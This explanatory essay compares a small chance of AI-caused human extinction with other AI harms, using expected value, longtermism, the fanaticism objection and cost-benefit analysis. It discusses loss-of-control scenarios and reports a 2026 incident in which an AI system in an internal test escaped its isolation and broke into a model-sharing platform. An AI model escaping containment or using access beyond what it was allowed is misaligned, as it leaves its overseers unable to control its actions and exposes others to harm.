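# Weighing a Small Chance of Human Extinction Against the Other Risks of Advanced AI

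## Extinction as one entry on a list of AI risks

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) differ greatly in likelihood and severity. Scammers already clone voices to steal money from families. Some researchers think a future AI system could escape human control and cause human extinction. Estimates of the chance of extinction are usually low and differ by large factors among experts, but extinction would be irreversible. A government, company or foundation with a limited budget therefore has to decide how much to spend on reducing this small and disputed risk and how much to spend on everything else. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers give conflicting answers, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they disagree about how to weigh a small probability of an enormous loss.

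### The risks on the list

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks) by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable output and loss of control. Systemic risks come from wide adoption rather than from any single failure or attacker, and the report discusses two of them, disruption of the labour market and damage to people's ability to make their own informed choices. This edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2025 edition covered all four, and a decision maker would still have to put them on the list.

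A budget holder also needs to know how often each harm occurs, how far it spreads and whether the world could recover from it. Many AI harms are frequent but limited in reach. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Lawyers have filed briefs citing precedents that an AI system made up. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes a graver case, in which the Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles to accuse families of fraud and demand large repayments, pushing tens of thousands of them into poverty. Even when each case is limited, the total harm can be large. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) links sycophantic AI, which reinforces whatever a user already believes,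 to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, so even a very low rate of such incidents would mean many victims.

Other harms would be rare, and humanity would survive them and could rebuild. Examples might include an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about disasters of this size. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, reading one another's reasons and revising their answers. For 18 of 24 AI risks, the experts on average gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody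 took new measures.

Those figures describe beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and "catastrophic" included outcomes far less severe than extinction. An event qualified if it killed more than a million people, about one in 8,000 of those alive, or caused a financial loss above $100 billion, even if nobody died. The survey is evidence that experts do not regard very large AI disasters as remote, but it provides little evidence about how likely extinction is.

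Loss of control is the entry on the list that could be irreversible. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that are able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed with enough access to do harm. Some experts think it plausible that this could lead to human extinction. Others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

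Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities. In July 2026 an AI system in an internal OpenAI test got past its isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* ("Will AI Escape Control and Destroy Humanity?"), an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, treats the incident as a real warning. It also notes the gap between carrying out one intrusion and being able to hold resources for long periods and stop people from intervening.

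Outcomes other than extinction could also be permanent. Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, which would include a worldwide dictatorship that never ended. The United Nations panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture. A risk that looks political and gradual can therefore also lead to a permanent catastrophe, so classifying a risk as "systemic" doesn't establish how bad its worst case is.

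In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* listed extinction from AI with dangers from other sources, rather than with other AI risks. Its single sentence called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The center, a non-profit organisation, gathered signatures from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

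The word "alongside" leaves open how much weight each risk should get. The signatories gave no probability of extinction and no rule for dividing money among the risks. They compared extinction from AI with dangers from outside AI, not with other AI harms such as deepfakes or wrongful fraud accusations. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, did call it crucial to address the harm that people around the world already feel. Even so, Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) records a surge of complaints after the statement, and after another open letter that spring, that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from AI's current victims.

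### Terms for weighing them

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of a flood that would kill 1,000 people has an expected death toll of 100, although the actual toll will be either 1,000 or zero.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and it need not rise in proportion to money. An extra $10,000 a year usually adds more utility to an income of $20,000 than to one of $2 million, and economists draw this as a curve that flattens as income grows. Risk aversion is a preference for a safer option over a riskier one with the same expected value, such as $50 in hand over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. A flattening utility curve is enough to make someone risk-averse. If utility is the square root of money, the sure $50 has a utility of about 7.1, while the coin toss has a 50% chance of a utility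 of 10 and so an expected utility of 5. Other forms of risk aversion exist, and they do not all favour the same choice.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A fair coin toss is risky but not ambiguous, because its odds are known, while a chance of extinction that experts put anywhere from 0.1% to 10% is ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as "unusually ambiguous".

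An outcome is irreversible if no later decision can undo it. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and copy. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would remain to repair the damage or learn from the mistake.

Waiting is a harder way to deal with uncertainty when the harm is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma is milder for a frequent harm because each year of delay, though damaging, also produces cases to study, whereas no one would survive an extinction to learn from it.

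### The size of a risk and the effect of an action

Money spent on preventing a catastrophe buys only a chance of preventing it, which is different from the probability that the catastrophe will happen. If nobody can do anything about a danger, that money achieves nothing, however likely or large the danger is.

Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about each risk twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to about 12%. For competitive dynamics, meaning races in which developers or states release unsafe systems, it fell from 16.6% to about 7%. The experts expected mitigation to reduce each risk by roughly ten percentage points, even though the first risk was larger.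 The comparison is rough because different experts may have imagined different policies, and a risk that starts higher has more room to fall.

The experts also expected those ten points of reduction from organisations and governments worldwide. A single ministry or foundation can account for only a small part of that, perhaps a hundredth of a point, and this smaller figure is the relevant one for its purposes.

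Standard risk management does not always keep the two quantities apart. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard, as advising managers to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That is expected value applied to the size of the problem. It can send most of the money to a danger that money barely reduces. To compare programmes, a decision maker needs the expected harm that each one averts:

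expected deaths averted = (probability before − probability after) × deaths if the harm occurs

### Three programmes for one budget

An invented example shows how the comparison works. A public agency can fund only one of three programmes. Programme A addresses a harm that is nearly certain to occur and would kill 100,000 people. Programme B addresses a disaster that would kill 50 million. Programme C addresses extinction, which would kill all 8 billion people alive. None of the figures is an estimate of a real risk.

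| Programme | Deaths if the harm occurs | Probability before | Probability after | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 90% | 45% | 45,000 |
| B | 50 million | 5% | 4% | 500,000 |
| C | 8 billion | 1% | 0.99% | 800,000 |

C has the highest expected value, followed by B, with A a distant third. But C lowers the probability of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points, so there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that the agency's money changes nothing. A has a 45% chance of preventing the harm it targets. Someone who finds it odd to prefer C is responding to a real difference between the options, and whether that reaction should count is one of the main disputes about risk aversion.

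Ranking the risks by expected deaths gives quite a different picture from ranking the programmes by the expected deaths they avert. Before anyone acts, the expected deaths are 90,000 from A's harm, 2.5 million from B's and 80 million from extinction. Extinction is 32 times as large a problem as B's disaster, but programme C averts only 1.6 times as many expected deaths as programme B.

Programme C's narrow lead depends on the inputs. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, and C still removes one-hundredth of it, the expected deaths averted fall to 80,000, which is below B's 500,000 but above A's 45,000. With the same proportional cut, C beats B only if the chance of extinction exceeds 0.625%, and it falls below A if that chance is under about 0.056%. At 10%, C would avert 8 million expected deaths. Actual estimates of extinction risk fall on both sides of 0.625%.

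Doubt about the remedy has the same effect as doubt about the danger. If the chance of extinction is 1% but the programme removes only one-thousandth of it, the result is again 80,000. A sceptic about AI takeover and a believer who thinks current safety research barely helps could therefore both fund B. In practice, the agency could also use past records to estimate how often a common harm occurs and how much a remedy would reduce it, while for extinction both estimates would rest on judgement.

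The table also simplifies by counting only deaths among people now alive, treating the probabilities as known, and leaving out any benefits of AI that a programme might delay. It assumes that work on one risk does not affect the other two. The main views on how to weigh extinction differ on these assumptions.

Those who maximise expected value over the whole future would also count among programme C's benefits all the people who could live in later centuries if humanity survives, which turns its narrow lead into an overwhelming one. Cost-benefit analysts who count only people now alive compare the programme's cost with what those people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Some economists would accept some extinction risk in return for the wealth and longer lives that advanced AI might bring. Advocates of precaution argue that when nobody can defend a figure for the probability, the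 severity of the worst outcome is reason enough to guard against it. Critics who put present harms first would spend the money on identifiable victims, as programme A does, before addressing a danger they consider speculative. Others, including Brauner and Chan, doubt that the agency has to choose between A and C, because they trace present harms and extinction risk to common causes.

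## Multiplying a small probability by the whole future

The comparison of programmes A, B and C counted only deaths among people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every later birth. There could be so many of these future people that, if they matter as much as people alive today, even a slight cut in the risk of extinction would outweigh almost any other use of the money.

### Counting the people who would never live

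The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this argument in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. Then 10¹⁶ people, or ten million billion, are still to come. Lowering the probability of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom considered this figure cautious because it leaves out settlement beyond Earth and conscious digital minds.

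Bostrom also proposed "maxipok", the rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligent AI, he starts instead from the interests of people now alive and tolerates far more risk. Ord brought the case to a wider public in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six and attributed roughly ten percentage points of that to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. He offered the numbers only as orders of magnitude.

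The most careful version of this argument is in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. As a benchmark for doing good in the present, Greaves and MacAskill use malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The $1 billion would therefore have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future people in expectation, each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives, and on their most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴, it does as much good as saving 100.

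The weakest assumption is that $1 billion of AI safety spending would remove 1% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard evidence shows how much such spending achieves, and they work out which assumptions would make bednets the better use of money. If only 10¹⁴ people are to come, the risk of catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion removes just 0.001% of that risk, then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would if spent on bednets. They consider that combination unreasonably pessimistic, but they call the issue contentious.

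Their result applies to the next sum of money spent while few funders work on the problem. They are not sure it would hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney conclude that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, which falls short of a case for very large investments. A government could therefore accept that its next billion should go to extinction risk without accepting that most of its budget should.

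Caring about the far future doesn't automatically lead to maxipok either. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines a choice about whether to form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero but lock in a more authoritarian society, reducing the value of the whole future by 5%. Without the government, humanity has a 99% chance of a future worth 100, for an expected value of 99, compared with 95 if the government is formed. Someone who follows maxipok would still choose the government because it removes the extinction risk. The rule is safe only if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to ideal, and Forethought argues that they are not. For instance, an immortal dictator could produce a society of almost any quality.

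### Programme C with future people included

If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, programme C saves a trillion (10¹²) lives in expectation by cutting the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Programme B averts 500,000 expected deaths, so C's lead over it grows from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of two million.

C also stays ahead at much lower probabilities of extinction. If it still removes one-hundredth of the risk, whatever the risk is, it beats B as long as the chance of extinction exceeds one in 200 million, and it beats A as long as that chance exceeds about one in 2.2 billion. When only living people counted, the threshold for beating B was 0.625%. With future people included, someone who thinks extinction from AI is a thousand times less likely than the 1% in the example would still choose C by a wide margin.

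These figures leave out any effect that A and B have on the long-run future, and even a small effect would matter. If preventing B's disaster also lowered the risk of extinction by one in 20 billion, it would save another 500,000 expected lives and double B's total. Once future people are counted, a programme's effect on extinction risk can matter more than its intended purpose, even if that effect is slight and accidental.

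Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, separates three premises behind this kind of reasoning: a life counts equally whenever it is lived, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in the lives it contains, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value. The first two make the value at stake enormous. The third, which critics have attacked most, lets a large enough value make up for a low probability, however small.

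### The fanaticism objection

To someone who maximises expected value, a gamble stays equally attractive if the probability of winning is halved and the prize is doubled. If value adds up across lives, the prize has no upper limit. So for any certain good, and any probability above zero, a large enough prize makes the gamble better than the certain good. Philosophers call this view fanaticism.

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the objection with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die. In a related puzzle, "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to produce an immense number of happy days in return.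 Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that doubting the stranger doesn't protect the victim, because the stranger can always raise the offer until paying has the higher expected value.

Arguments about existential risk can also depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, notes that Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form seems to favour giving up enormous amounts of good for a change in probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If the estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of lives is 10⁵⁰. Multiplying that by 10⁻³⁰ gives 10²⁰, over ten billion times the present population of the world. On these numbers, a project with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of preventing extinction is better than one that is certain to save everybody now alive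 from some lesser disaster. Yet if humanity had made one such attempt every second since the Big Bang, the chance that even one of them would have worked would be less than one in a trillion.

The usual practical defence of expected value is that it works well in the long run, because the average result of many similar gambles comes close to the expected one. Kosonen points out that this defence fails for gambles like these. Nobody will get anything like 10³⁰ tries, so always taking them is overwhelmingly likely to turn out worse than always refusing them.

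### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

Some philosophers accept the conclusion, arguing mainly that every way of avoiding it has consequences at least as hard to believe. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present the problem as a paradox, which Greaves and MacAskill summarise. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives seems better than saving 1,000 for certain. If the probability is multiplied by 0.99 again and the number of lives by ten, the new gamble seems better still. After about 6,900 such steps, the probability of saving anyone has fallen to 10⁻³⁰. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from step to step, then the last gamble is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain.

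Someone who rejects that conclusion can deny that "better than" carries over from step to step, so that a person can prefer each gamble to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. Alternatively, they can reject one of the steps, and Beckstead and Thomas call a theory that does this timid. At some point in the sequence, a timid decision maker won't give up a hundredth of the chance of winning, even for a prize a trillion times larger. Putting an upper limit on utility makes a decision maker timid in this way. Kosonen shows that if value otherwise adds up across people, a decision maker with capped utility will also sometimes choose a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

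In a 2022 defence of fanaticism, Wilkinson objected that many theories that avoid it make a person's willingness to gamble depend on the total value in the world, including value that the choice cannot affect. Someone deciding between two charities might then have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. That seems absurd, but intuitions differ on whether it is more absurd than staking everyone alive on a 10⁻³⁰ chance.

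The most direct alternative is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as Bradley Monton proposed in 2019. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues for this from the limits of evidence rather than from a wish to avoid awkward conclusions. Evidence is usually too imprecise to show whether a very improbable outcome has a chance of 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰. If no evidence supports either number, none supports the result of multiplying one of them by 10⁵².

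Discounting has its own problems, including the "money pump", which Kosonen regards as a difficult challenge. A money pump is a series of trades, each attractive when offered, that leaves a person worse off whatever happens. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below one in a million. Plan X saves one person for certain, and plan Y has a one-in-10,000 chance of saving a million. They prefer Y, which saves 100 people in expectation. Then they learn that neither plan will go ahead unless a sponsor agrees, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. Plan Y's overall chance of success is now one in ten million, so they ignore it and pay a small fee to switch to X. If the sponsor then agrees, Y's chance returns to one in 10,000, and they pay again to switch back. They would have ended up with the same plan and paid no fees if they had kept Y throughout. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid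 this, such as making a plan at the start and keeping to it even when a later trade looks attractive.

Tarsney looks for a position between requiring fanaticism and forbidding it. He argues that people who dislike fanaticism should object to any trade of a certain improvement for a tiny shift in probability, even when no outcome has a tiny probability. But as a general rule, that objection conflicts with three modest principles: preferences should not run in a circle, an option that is clearly better in every case should be preferred, and any outcome could be better or worse. A chain of trades shows roughly why. Suppose a person whose future is certain to be splendid repeatedly accepts a small guaranteed benefit in return for an added one-in-a-million risk of extinction. After a million trades, extinction is certain and the person has gained only a million small benefits. If the original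 future was splendid enough, they would much rather have kept it. Tarsney concludes that rationality may allow people to have no settled preference in such cases, so an agency could fund the long shot or decline it without being irrational.

In separate work, Tarsney has proposed a rule that makes this middle position more specific. One option stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney proposes that rationality requires only that people reject dominated options. On its own, this rule seems to decide very few choices. For example, neither a certain gain of 1 nor an even chance of gaining 3 dominates the other, because the first gives a better chance of getting at least 1 and the second gives a better chance of getting 3.

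The comparison changes once the total includes everything else in the world whose value is uncertain. Suppose this background follows a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with fairly thick tails, and typically lies about 10 units from its average. The certain gain reduces the chance of ending up below any very low total by about 10%, while the gamble, an even chance of 3, reduces it by about 13%. The gamble also reduces that chance by more at every higher total, so it dominates. It also has the higher expected value.

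A 10⁻³⁰ chance of a prize cannot reduce the chance of a very bad total by more than one part in 10³⁰, however large the prize is. In this model it dominates a certain gain only if the background uncertainty is about 10³⁰ times as large as that gain. For a one-in-10,000 chance, like programme C's, the uncertainty need only be about 10,000 times as large. Uncertainty about humanity's whole future is easily that large compared with what A or B could achieve. So Tarsney's rule tends to give the same answer as expected value about programmes like C, but it lets people refuse gambles with much smaller chances. How small the chance must be depends on how uncertain the background is.

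### Whether a 1% risk is tiny

A 1% chance of extinction is far larger than 10⁻³⁰. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis (2022) argues that worries about Pascal's mugging should not arise for probabilities of one in a million or more, because people routinely and sensibly guard against risks of that size. Airline pilots train for engine failures, though a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours and the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure is below one in a million per flight. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, though the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Lewis says these precautions waste money only if their costs exceed their expected benefits, and that the small probability is not a separate objection.

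The fanaticism objection, though, is mainly about the chance that one actor will prevent the danger. Programme C has a one-in-10,000 chance of making the difference, a hundred times Lewis's threshold. The $1 billion in Greaves and MacAskill's example has a one-in-100,000 chance, ten times the threshold. If effects are proportional to spending, a donor who contributes $10,000 of that billion has a one-in-10-billion chance, which Lewis would count as "reasonably pascalian". Greaves and MacAskill accept that the worry is stronger for individuals than for whole societies.

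It is hard to defend a rule under which a society should act but none of its members should contribute. A group of 100,000 donors could raise the billion by giving $10,000 each, but nobody would give anything if each dismissed their own chance as negligible. Lewis makes the same point about crossing the road. Failing to look both ways once carries perhaps an eight in a million risk of serious injury, but a lifetime of not looking is dangerous, and a country where nobody looked would have many more deaths. Lewis therefore relaxes the threshold, requiring only that the probability reach one in a million under at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions. Kosonen also examines whether people who discount small probabilities should consider what a group can achieve, and finds problems with that approach too.

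Tarsney questions whether the actor's chance of making a difference is the right quantity. Even without a particular funder's help, humanity has a substantial chance of surviving and some chance of going extinct, and the funding shifts a little probability from extinction to survival. Programme C raises the chance of survival from 99% to 99.01%. Neither number is small, so a policy of ignoring improbable outcomes does not apply. The tiny probability appears only when decision makers consider what difference they will make, and Tarsney thinks altruists should care about how things turn out rather than about their own contribution.

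Estimates of how many people will live in the future can also depend on small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill observe that the largest imaginable future tends to dominate the average, even if hardly anyone believes in it. For instance, a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system would give their middle estimate of 10¹⁸ future people. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million should drop that scenario. If that leaves only the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴, programme C still saves ten billion lives in expectation, 20,000 times as many as B. Fanaticism is a serious objection to arguments that rely on 10⁵² lives or a 10⁻³⁰ chance, but the case for programme C relies on neither.

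One reader of Lewis's essay replied that the origin of a probability matters more than its size. Astronomers can derive a one-in-a-trillion chance from observations, whereas the probability that AI will cause extinction is largely a matter of judgement and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. In response, Lewis proposed lowering the estimate, by a factor of 100 or more if necessary, and then using it like any other. Even with its effect cut by a factor of 100, Programme C would save ten billion expected lives using Bostrom's 10¹⁶, or 100 million using the cautious 10¹⁴.

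### If the danger never passes

All these totals depend on the assumption that if humanity survives this century, it will probably have a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction risk is high now are often not entitled to that assumption. If each later century is as dangerous as this one, surviving the present danger gives humanity only a limited amount of time before a later one causes extinction.

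With the same risk in every later century, the expected number of centuries still to come is roughly one divided by that risk. At 1% per century, humanity can expect about 100 more. The benefit of a programme that acts only on this century's risk is therefore:

expected centuries gained = cut in this century's risk ÷ risk in each later century

Programme C cuts extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points. The table shows the value of that reduction at different levels of later risk, assuming ten billion lives per century.

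| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Expected future lives saved by C |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 million |
| 1% | 100 | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.0001% | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The trillion lives calculated earlier appear only in the last row, where the risk has fallen to one in a million per century. If the risk stays at 1% per century, C is worth one ten-thousandth as many lives.

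Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, including this one, and that a programme removes a fixed share of this century's risk. The formula also implies that a higher risk would not strengthen the case for the programme. It would make the reduction larger but shorten the expected future by the same factor, so the two effects would cancel out. Removing one-hundredth of this century's risk is worth one-hundredth of a century whether the risk is 1% or 20%, and removing all of it is worth one century.

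Programme C still ranks first in every row of the table. At a constant 1% risk it saves 100 million future lives in expectation, 200 times as many as B. But its lead now depends much more on how well the remedy works. With a trillion lives at stake, C could have been two million times less effective and still matched B. Under constant risk, it falls behind B if it removes less than about one part in 20,000 of this century's danger, and sceptics about current safety research could reasonably expect it to remove less than that.

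The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils". On this view, which Ord shares, the present is unusually dangerous because people have acquired the means to destroy themselves before learning to control them, and the risk will fall sharply if they get through. By Thorstad's calculation, a fall in risk from 1% to 0.1% per century would recover only a thousandth of the original trillion. For the reply to succeed, the risk has to drop to something like one in a million fairly soon and stay there. If ten more centuries with a 10% risk each follow the present one before humanity reaches safety, it has a 35% chance of getting through them, and the value of programme C falls to about a third. With fifty such centuries, the chance is about 0.5%.

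Advanced AI might bring about such a fall by helping people detect and prevent other dangers, but it might also create new ones. Space settlement could also lower the risk, since a disaster on one planet would not necessarily reach the others. It would do little against a hostile AI system that could travel between settlements, and Greaves and MacAskill note that in the standard scenario, an AI that took over would itself settle the stars.

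### When the expected value does not exist

Settlement in space creates a further problem, because it could make the future too uncertain to have an expected value at all. Wilkinson introduces the difficulty with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, the player gains 2; on the second, loses 2; on the third, gains 8/3; and the prizes and penalties go on growing in the same pattern. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series:

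1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

The terms sum to about 0.69 in that order. They sum to about 1.04 if two positive terms come before each negative one (1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + ...), and other orders can produce any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value. Someone who relies on expected value alone therefore cannot compare the game with anything, even another round of the same game.

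The far future may have the same structure. Wilkinson models civilisation as a collection of settlements that the expansion of the universe eventually carries too far apart to affect one another. Each settlement may die out or found a new one, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. Life in them may be good or bad on average. Very large totals are improbable in this model, but their probability falls so slowly as they grow that the possible good futures add an infinite amount to the expected value and the possible bad ones subtract an infinite amount. The expected value is therefore undefined.

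Doubting the model doesn't help much. Suppose a decision maker gives it a one-in-1,000 chance of being right and is sure that otherwise the future contains exactly 10¹⁶ lives. The expected value is then 0.999 × 10¹⁶ plus one-thousandth of an undefined quantity, which is also undefined. The same is true of every option, including programmes A and B, because the same far future may follow whichever one the agency funds. A decision maker can avoid the problem only by giving this model, and every other model like it, a probability of exactly zero. Ignoring probabilities below one in a million would not clearly justify that, because a speculative model of cosmic settlement is not obviously that unlikely.

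In Invariant Value Theory, his proposed repair, Wilkinson ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, discards the same small share of probability at each end, say the worst 1% and the best 1%, and calculates the expected value of the rest. He then repeats this with 0.1%, 0.01% and ever smaller shares. If the results settle on a number, that number is the option's value. When good and bad futures are exactly balanced, each discarded good outcome has a bad counterpart and the value is zero. If an action also saves a life worth 5 units today, every result is 5 units higher, so saving the life is better than doing nothing. To compare options whose results never settle on a number, Wilkinson subtracts the outcome values of one option from those of the other at each rank before discarding the ends.

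The theory restores sensible comparisons but breaks the independence principle, under which a preference between two options should survive when each is mixed with the same third one. Discounting small probabilities also breaks this principle, which is how the sponsor in the money pump could reverse a preference between plans X and Y. Wilkinson also considers replacing expected value with a rule that builds in risk aversion, such as a form of risk-weighted expected utility, but argues that this model of the future does not require this.

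The repaired theory is also more fanatical than the original. If good futures are more likely than equally large bad ones, any increase in the chance of survival, however slight, outranks any finite benefit to people alive today. Programme C would then beat A and B even if it cut the risk by only 10⁻³⁰, so the figure of a trillion lives no longer affects the ranking. If bad futures are more likely, reducing the risk of extinction makes things worse, and if the two are exactly balanced, it makes no difference. The choice between C and B would therefore depend on whether the far future is more likely to be good than bad. Wilkinson expects later civilisations to try more often to make their descendants happy than miserable, and to succeed more often than chance, but he allows that more complicated models of the future could defeat even the repaired theory.

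## Cost-benefit analysis that counts only people now alive

Someone who gives no weight to future generations can still think that governments spend too little on preventing extinction. Extinction would kill eight billion people, and governments already have a standard way to price reductions in the risk of death, which they use to decide whether a road barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost. An analyst can apply the same method to extinction without estimating how many people will live in later centuries or how safe those centuries will be.

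### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the sum governments use to value preventing one expected death, about $10 million in the United States. Economists derive it from small risks. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. To find out what people would pay, researchers ask them, or look at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

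The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner applied this kind of cost-benefit analysis to human extinction in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). His *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) explains the method with tsunamis. If a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, the average toll is 2,500 deaths a year, and a society should compare the yearly cost of protection with the expected yearly loss.

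*The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviewed Posner's book and worked through its calculations. Posner set aside superintelligent machines as decades away and concentrated on dangers such as asteroids. He put the cost of a ten-kilometre asteroid impact at $600 trillion by counting six billion deaths, doubling that number to include people who would never be born, and valuing each life at $50,000. He used such a low value because he divided the usual figure by 100 for any risk of death below one in a million. A two-kilometre asteroid impact is more likely, so he valued its 1.5 billion victims at $2 million each, for a total of $3 quadrillion. On these figures, killing a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as killing everyone. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for reducing the value persuasive.

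Posner also worked backwards from actual budgets. Dividing the yearly spending on a danger by the loss it would cause gives the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. Governments spent about $4 million a year on asteroids, which implies a probability of roughly one in 800 million for the impact of a two-kilometre asteroid. The scientific estimate was about one in 250,000, so Posner concluded that governments should spend more. As Parson objected, the test leaves out how much the spending reduces the risk. The best level of spending depends on the probability, the loss and the elasticity of the risk, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

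### What a safer decade is worth to Americans

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to three risks together, using Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade. Such an event would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

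They then propose a package of measures, including vaccine development, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, the benefit works out as follows:

- 0.1 points × 5/9 × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 expected lives saved
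- 181,500 lives × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion, discounted at 7% a year for ten years ≈ $646 billion

The package passes the cost-benefit test even though Shulman and Thornley chose a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive in 2025. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, and the analysis uses a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

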